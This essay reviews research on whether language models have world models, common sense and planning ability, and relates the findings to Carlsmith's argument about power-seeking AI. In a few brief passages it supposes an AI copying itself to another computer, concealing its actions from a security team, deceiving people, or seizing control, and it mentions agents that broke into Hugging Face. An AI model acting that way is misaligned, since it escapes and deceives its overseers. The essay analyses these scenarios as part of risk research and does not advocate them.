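In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could read the board if they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by colour. In 2024, researchers who traced the network's calculations concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each work in certain positions. These findings are compatible, since many narrow rules could together produce a mostly correct board.

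In another 2024 study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks produced valid turns almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some in physically impossible places. These errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. With detours at about 1% of turns, the success rate of a network that had been almost perfect fell to around two-thirds. Networks trained on random routes coped better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because they had seen more of the possible turns.

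### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered anything about gravity. The paper draws on the history of astronomy, in which Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths very well by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained why the planets follow those paths and also applied to new problems.

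The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next token, just as developers do with text. The network predicted new solar systems extremely well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet would stay where it was.

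Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out what produced these predictions. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learning system has to favour some rules over others when it goes beyond its examples, a tendency called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the quantities in Newton's theory. The probe tests this in four steps.

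1. The researchers choose a world model and define its states. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For orbits they made 100 datasets with 100 examples each.
3. They train a separate copy of the network briefly on each dataset.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs and check how the predictions for different inputs relate to one another.

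For a simple world with a limited number of states and yes-or-no answers, the probe produces two scores. In these formulas, *m*(*x*) is a copy's prediction for input *x*, and the probability is taken over all the copies and pairs of inputs:

respecting state = P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*), given that *x* and *x′* are in the same state]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*), given that *x* and *x′* are in different states]

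Both scores are necessary because a network that answered "yes" to everything would always treat identical states alike but never tell different states apart. For orbits, where the quantities are continuous, the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state directly. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

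A second experiment tested gravity itself. By Newton's law, the force between the sun and a planet is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered the correct law every time.

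The network didn't need the law to predict the orbits it was trained on. An undisturbed planet follows a smooth, repeating curve, so continuing the curve from earlier positions gives the right answer. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the strange formulas show that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but not that the network itself calculates the nested cosines in them.

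The task may also have been impossible. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so its positions barely reveal it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by providing the true force at two moments in each test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again failed to find Newton's law.

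### Bundles of heuristics or partial models?

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Their Othello results support this. They trained several kinds of network to make legal moves more than 99% of the time, then trained some of them further to draw the board. The drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, so the networks had kept enough information about the board to predict a legal move but had lost much of the rest.

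Other results from the same study are consistent with a different view, that networks learn partial world models that improve with suitable training. Vafa and colleagues gave networks new tasks that depended on the whole board, such as deciding which colour had more discs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got 95.6% of these answers right if it had first been trained to predict Othello moves, compared with 75.4% without that training. Learning to predict moves had taught it a good deal about the board that was useful for other tasks.

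Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received positions. With 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001 and has to learn the layout of space from examples. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. Calculating gravity requires distances, which the network could not measure accurately with such a rough layout.

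In a simplified version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added small random errors to past positions during training so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes, and varied how many past positions it could use. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of orbits, almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that used 100 positions, and could read Newton's gravitational force equally well from one that used only the last two. Yet the Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because it was less sensitive to errors in the data. Training that rewards only prediction may therefore favour a model that has not learned the underlying law.

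This weakens the claim that networks of this type cannot represent gravity, but it doesn't show that a network would learn to do so unaided. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know. Their simulated systems also all had a sun of the same mass, so the network had less to infer. They showed that the force could be read from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether it guided the network on new tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, more data improved the network's map of space, but with 7,000 bins the improvement slowed markedly as the data grew, so scale alone looks like an inefficient way to fix that fault.

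It is less clear how far any of this applies to large, general-purpose language models, since they train on far more varied data. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

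The task was easier than it sounds for a system that recognised what the numbers represented. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force depends only on the distance, and one known force is enough to calculate the others. In the researchers' printed example, the planet moves from about 27 to 25.6 units from the sun, which should raise the force by about 11%. Such models are usually trained on textbooks that contain Newton's law, so they probably failed either to recognise when to apply it or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. Either would be a real weakness, but a different one from the orbit network's. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

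*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how grounding might arise during training. The researchers built small models because large ones are too complicated to interpret directly. Their data came from transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what was happening at the time. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the "book" in a scene was connected to the spoken word "book". The models learned to give the spoken word "book" a higher probability after a scene with a book than after a scene with a toy, and how often the words occurred together didn't fully explain the difference. The researchers traced the effect to components in the middle of the network that fetch the relevant item from the scene. They found the same pattern when they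 replaced the notes with photographs.

Floridi and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this work. They argued that a scene description or a photograph is another representation, so the models had only learned to match one set of representations with another. That is a fair objection to calling the result a solution to Harnad's problem, but ordinary prediction training still produced a mechanism that uses evidence about the present situation to choose the right word.

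The view that language models learn a partial model of the world explains more of the evidence so far than the view that they rely on heuristics. It accounts for the altered Othello boards and the benefit of learning moves first, and it allows for the mistakes. The heuristics view is still better for predicting where these systems fail, which is in situations that the training data covered thinly.

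### Which kind of grounding does the risk argument need?

Poor grounding weakens Carlsmith's first premise only if it degrades the forecasts a system uses to plan. This suggests useful prediction and control are enough for the risk argument, even if the grounding is borrowed.

The orbit experiments show that this answer needs to be more specific. A planner has to compare the effects of actions it hasn't taken, and it may be unable to do so even if it predicts familiar sequences accurately. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions predicts where the planet will go if nothing disturbs it, but not where it would go after a collision. Likewise, a system might predict very well how a company's emails usually continue and still misjudge what the staff would do if they caught it copying itself to another computer. The risk argument therefore requires a world model that covers the effects of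 interventions, including some that are rare or absent in the training data. Critics are right to demand evidence of such a model, and high scores at predicting text don't provide it.

Borrowed grounding may provide much of such a model. People have written in great detail about computers, banks, contracts and each other, so text covers much of what a strategist needs. Text covers unprecedented events least well, and an attempt by AI systems to take control would be one. But an agent can also learn from results. When it runs a command, the output shows the present state of a particular computer without anyone having to describe it first. Floridi and colleagues classify such outputs as more content for the model to process, but they still let an agent discover that a forecast was wrong and try something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that systems can act effectively on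 computers even though philosophers still dispute whether they are grounded. People and institutions are harder to learn about this way, because they respond more slowly and a failed attempt may make them wary.

The hide-and-seek players came to compete for blocks and ramps because controlling them led to reward. Their barricades obstructed opponents whether or not anything inside the players referred to a block. This counts against a possible objection that a system needs referential grounding to seek power because its goals must be about the world.

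Meaning does affect whether people can direct such a system. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may be partly "alien", in that a model could track features that help with prediction and control without dividing up the world as people do. Developers who trained such a system to avoid harming people couldn't be sure that it had learned the category they meant, even if it behaved well in every case they checked. Such a mismatch wouldn't undermine Carlsmith's first premise, because the system could still plan and act effectively. It would support his third premise, that it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do.

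## How much everyday common sense do they have?

A system can represent part of the world accurately and still overlook something that any adult would take into account. For most of the 2010s, the best-known test for this was the Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical one, the reader has to say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know that an object fits into a container only if the container is larger.

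Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program can do well by joking and changing the subject. He set out the details with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each sentence was paired with another that differed by a word or two and had the opposite answer. The designers also avoided sentences that a program could resolve by counting which words often occur together.

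By 2019, language models that researchers had trained further on similar sentences scored above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote a review called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. But the high scores did little to settle whether the models had common sense, because the test relied on the assumption that nothing could pass it without common sense, and the models that passed still failed other questions that people find just as easy. A high score could mean that a model had acquired common sense in some areas, or that it had picked up patterns in text that the test's designers had missed.

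### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to many more systems for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose "walk", usually citing the short distance and the fuel saved. Over ten attempts, five models were right every time, fifteen some of the time and 33 never.

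Opper also had another company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the article's scores put the number at 46, since seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. The human figure is hard to interpret because people chose between two buttons with little reason to think. Some of the wrong answers were probably careless, and few of those who chose "walk" would have set off without the car. Opper has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the kind of "context engineering" that the article recommends.

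Some of the right answers are puzzling too. Perplexity's model Sonar first answered "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes more pollution than a short drive. Its next ten answers gave the same argument but concluded "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the much newer GPT-5.2 was never right. It is hard to believe that the smaller model has more common sense.

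### Distance and purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that "drive" is ambiguous evidence. A model might give that answer because the car has to be there, or because it tends to prefer driving in any question of this kind. To separate the two, they examined seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. They calculated a score for each distance *d*:

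s(*d*) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two trips, one to wash the car and one to buy coffee. For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative and stay about the same, because the car has to be there whatever the distance.

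In every model, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and it began to favour driving to the car wash only at two kilometres. The models did take the purpose of the trip into account, but only as one consideration to weigh against distance. Six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving there at every distance, but its score fell in the same way. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, with a slightly different question and a written explanation, the same model was right only once in ten attempts.

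Li and colleagues also tried blanking out or rewording parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the purpose had smaller effects in both directions. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, so they treat this result as only a rough indication. Both experiments are also limited because the models could not write anything before answering, and a reasoning model might correct its initial answer.

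### Pairs of questions

For a test that allows models to reason, Li and colleagues returned to the idea behind the Winograd schema and wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words at most. In one version, an unstated requirement makes the more laborious option necessary. In the other it doesn't, for instance because a couch has become a lamp, which a person can carry. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both before a pair entered the test. The measure, which they call selectivity, is

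S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often a model chooses the laborious option when the requirement applies and p_R is how often it chooses that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always chose "drive" would have a perfect p_A but a selectivity of zero.

| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
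| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models tested in July 2026 applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Nine of the ten were less selective than the human raters, though the raters' score is inflated because their answers were used to choose the test questions.

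Both kinds of error lower the score, but missing a real requirement can have worse consequences than imagining one. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks the same distance to a car wash can't get their car washed. The five most selective models missed at most 4% of real requirements. They were often overcautious, but they seldom recommended something that couldn't work.

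The main exception was the car wash type of question, in which an object has to be present at the destination. The ten models answered these correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 got 47% right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. However, this part of the test had only 16 scenarios.

### A wider range of questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular mistake. One question asks whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, its reasoning mode, scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%.

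Tang also measured consistency, the share of questions that a model got right on every run. For every model, consistency was between 6 and 16 points lower than accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered correctly 74.3% of the time but got only 58% of the questions right on every run. Consistency may matter more than accuracy to anyone relying on such a model, because the model may get a question wrong after earlier answering it correctly.

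Models did worst on questions of the car wash type and on questions about what someone can see from a particular position, averaging 40% on each. They did best on exponential growth, at 95%, perhaps because textbooks are full of such puzzles. Extended thinking raised overall scores by only about three points. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 33 points on remarks that people don't mean literally, but lowered it by 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word.

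BrainBench has several flaws. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results list 300 answers per model for 100 questions, which implies three runs. Each category would then have only 15 answers per model, and the 20-point loss would represent three answers. All eight models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and another language model marked the answers. Most importantly, Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people without testing people on them in a controlled study. That claim needs checking, because more than a quarter of Rapidata's participants got the car wash question wrong.

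Common sense also includes knowing what other people believe and want. Psychologists test this in children with stories. In one, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to work out where the owner will look for it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that GPT-3 largely failed such tests, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini passed many of the standard versions. Small changes to the stories could still make the newer models fail, and their moral judgements sometimes changed when researchers reworded a question. A system that had to deceive people over a long period would need this kind of understanding at least as much as everyday knowledge about things like cars.

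### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Language models can explain that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The dispute is about whether their mistakes show a lack of common sense or a failure to apply knowledge they have.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question under several sets of instructions, with 20 attempts for each. With no instructions, the model never gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Telling it that the user's car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts, raised the score only to 30%. Instructing it instead to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised the score to 85%. Adding the facts to these instructions brought it to 95%, and further background to 100%. In all 17 correct answers under the four-step instructions alone, the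 model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it had centred the description on the person. The model already had the relevant knowledge, and stating the goal first made it more likely to use it.

The improvement was fragile. Jo's follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the same four steps worked 100 times out of 100 on their own. When Jo added them to the 60-line instructions for an interview coach, Jo's own product, they worked in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. A language model produces its text in order, so reasoning that comes after an answer can't improve that answer. One reply recommended walking and then correctly explained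 why the car had to be there.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that models don't always use what they know. It tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, each presented with numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that a model had already failed. The way the models failed is more revealing. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44% of all tasks, and declined in only 27%.

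The researchers took replies from four models that had mentioned the problem but still complied, and asked each model about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. Their conclusion is convincing for these cases but unsurprising, since the original replies had already mentioned the problem. The result is weaker evidence about the replies that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60% for DeepSeek-R1.

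Song and colleagues think language models are weak at what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response. They attribute this to the models' design and to training on text prediction. The wrong car wash answers fit that description, since walking is the sensible way to cover 50 metres on almost any other errand. But Claude Opus 4.6 gets the question right, which suggests that the design doesn't make the mistake unavoidable.

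A prompt that raises the score on such questions may also do so for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.04. One prompt asked for the conditions the goal depends on. Another told the models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With that prompt, DeepSeek-R1 recognised real requirements almost as well as before but was far more likely to apply absent ones, so its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Jo tested no version of the question in which walking was right, and every SaliTrap task is impossible, so neither shows that a better-prompted model can tell whether a requirement applies. Jo's record of how the model described the task is some evidence that it can, at least for one question.

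Whether models lack knowledge or fail to use it matters for forecasts. If models lacked the facts, developers would have to find or create text that contains them, whereas longer reasoning or a second model that checks the first may be enough if the problem is using the facts at the right moment. But common sense also requires picking out the relevant fact from thousands of irrelevant ones without a hint, which is harder than producing a fact on request. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem, and a system acting on its own would face it constantly.

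### Learning or memorisation?

Once a failure becomes famous, the question and its answer spread across the internet and end up in training data. A later model that answers correctly may have learned the general point or only the example. Wunderlich's results appeared four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for the 53 models to have trained on it, but models tested later may have.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of models failing at common sense. If a girl called Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers changed only the numbers and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. GPT-4o did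 best, with an average of 59% across the versions and three ways of wording the instructions, and many models were close to zero.

The same models did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. That question also requires adding Alice to her sisters and has the same answer. The models could therefore do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps when asked about her brother's sisters.

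The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later, answered the original almost perfectly, even with Bob in Alice's place, but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. To test whether training on the published problem could cause this pattern, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. Its score rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most of the original versions and stayed high with Bob in Alice's place, but it still failed the version with both. The experiment doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on the problem, but it shows that a model can seem to have learned a general skill when it can solve only close variants of the problems it was trained on.

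Reasoning models did better, but their results could still vary widely. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, yet it solved about 80% of the problems in a demanding high-school mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had trained on similar problems. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that the test problems are not very diverse. The large, systematic swings in accuracy are still good evidence that these models had not learned a general method.

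The car wash results from July 2026 are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on all 16 scenarios in which an object had to be present, and it correctly changed many of its answers when the object no longer had to be there. Memorising one viral question would not produce these results, since most of the scenarios can't have been famous. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on the same type of question, which suggests that improvement depends on how developers train a particular model and doesn't come automatically with each new release. None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026, so current models may well do better.

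### Do trick questions predict failure in real work?

Wunderlich doubts that a model that can't manage one obvious step can handle a business process with many. Li and colleagues add that requests for practical advice often have the same structure as these test questions, as when the nearest pharmacy can't fill a particular prescription. Both points are plausible, but none of these studies measured whether models that fail such questions also fail more often at real work.

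Failures on trick questions may be only weakly connected to failures on real tasks. Researchers choose trick questions because models get them wrong, so the questions overrepresent models' weaknesses. They also leave out information that an agent might have in a real task, such as a calendar, a map and the car's location. And models find different questions hard than people do, so failing a question that is easy for people is weak evidence that a model will fail a harder one. A person who couldn't work out how many sisters Alice's brother has would not be able to solve competition mathematics problems, but DeepSeek-R1 often solved them.

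The same mismatch means we can't safely assume that a model with excellent technical scores will handle ordinary situations. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity, depends heavily on whether a system can recover from its mistakes. An agent that arrived at a car wash without the car would find out immediately and could go back for it, but one that misjudged what a security team would notice might not get a second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were bad at concealing what they had done. That could reflect a lack of common sense about people, but the agents may also have had no particular reason to hide.

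## Can they plan?

AI researchers studied planning long before language models existed, mostly in a simplified form called classical planning, in which the planner knows the whole situation and the result of every action is certain. For several years, the best-known finding about planning in language models was that they failed even easy problems of this kind. If they kept failing, that would count directly against Carlsmith's first premise.

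### A problem with three blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give the standard definition. A classical planning problem has three parts,

P = ⟨D, I, G⟩,

where I is the initial state, G is the goal, and D is the domain, which lists the facts that can be true and the actions available. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). If the preconditions hold in state *s*, the action leads to the state

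*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I, meets every precondition along the way and ends in a state containing every fact in G.

Suppose a hand can move one block at a time. Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The hand can unstack C from A because C is on A, nothing is on C and the hand is empty. Unstacking makes those three facts false, and makes it true that the hand is holding C and that nothing is on A. Reaching the goal takes six actions.

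| Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | C on A; B on the table |
| 1. Unstack C from A | A and B on the table; C in the hand |
| 2. Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | A and C on the table; B in the hand |
| 4. Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5. Pick up A | B on C; A in the hand |
| 6. Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The problem is tricky because the two parts of the goal interfere with each other. Putting B on C first buries A at the bottom of the pile. If A is instead cleared and put on B right away, it has to come off again before B can be moved.

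Planning makes a good test because checking a plan is easy even when finding one is hard. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million, but a program can follow any proposed plan step by step to check whether it works. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of the plan. They can also generate new problems at any level of difficulty, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

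### Disguised blocks

PlanBench, developed by planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, included 600 problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 solved 210 of them and GPT-3.5 solved eight. When the researchers gave 50 people one problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

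The researchers then disguised the problems by changing the words, for example replacing "pick up" with "attack" and "unstack" with "feast". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal description. Drew McDermott introduced such disguises at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on what the names meant.

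In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compared GPT-4's improved scores to a job candidate's answer to "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates asked this may have had to reason about it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

The comparison with people is incomplete, because the 50 participants saw only the ordinary version, and most people would also find it harder to plan a series of attacks and feasts. But GPT-4 had trouble with more than the strange words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even after being told what each word stood for.

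In their 2023 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into two jobs: discovering which actions are available and what they do, and arranging some of them in an order that works. They thought language models had an advantage at the first job because of their broad knowledge, but were very bad at the second. They therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and a separate program checks them. In one test, GPT-4 received feedback from the program on what was wrong with each plan, for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, it solved 41 of 50 ordinary blocks problems that it had previously failed, but only five of 50 disguised ones. The group had earlier found that models were no better at checking plans than at making them, so a model could not replace the outside checker.

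The first reasoning models weakened the case that language models can't plan on their own. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition that could never be true. The model identified 27 of these as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. A classical planner solved all 600 original problems, in about a quarter of a second each.

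### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models still had a basic weakness. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on four puzzles that the researchers could gradually make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

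M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is seven moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

Models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus presented their paper as support for what he and Kambhampati had argued for years.

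In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and the test counted every answer to them as a failure. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't do it in a boat that holds three.

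Lawsen also argued that the models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out, not because the models couldn't solve it. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution with 12 disks but not with 13. When someone else repeated the test, a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

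The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it affects only part of one of the four tests. The output limit can't explain most of the Hanoi failures. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, and the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped early by choice, which may be true of some answers. Writing a correct Hanoi program doesn't show much planning ability, since the standard solution is a common textbook exercise.

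The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning. A simple rule determines every move, so the solver never has to search among alternatives. A long solution mainly tests whether a model can carry out a known plan without error. Lawsen points out that blocks problems with much shorter solutions can be harder, because many moves are possible at each step.

### Language models against classical planners

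Better evidence comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a 2025 paper by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who updated it in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include stacking blocks, running a lift, delivering packages and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The blocks problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

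Each model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools. An answer counted only if a checking program accepted the plan. The researchers also ran three classical planners on the same problems, with 30 minutes for each. Two of the planners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won sections of the 2023 competition.

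| Problems solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With one attempt per problem, a lead of 11 is too small to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better planner than Scorpion Maidu. The results also varied widely by domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running all three classical planners would have solved at least 253 problems, more than any single language model did.

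Even so, the claim that language models can't plan without an outside checker no longer holds for the best models on problems of this kind. Several of their plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift, so models don't always fail when the solution is long. A user would still want a checker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 problems and nothing in its design guarantees that a plan it produces will work.

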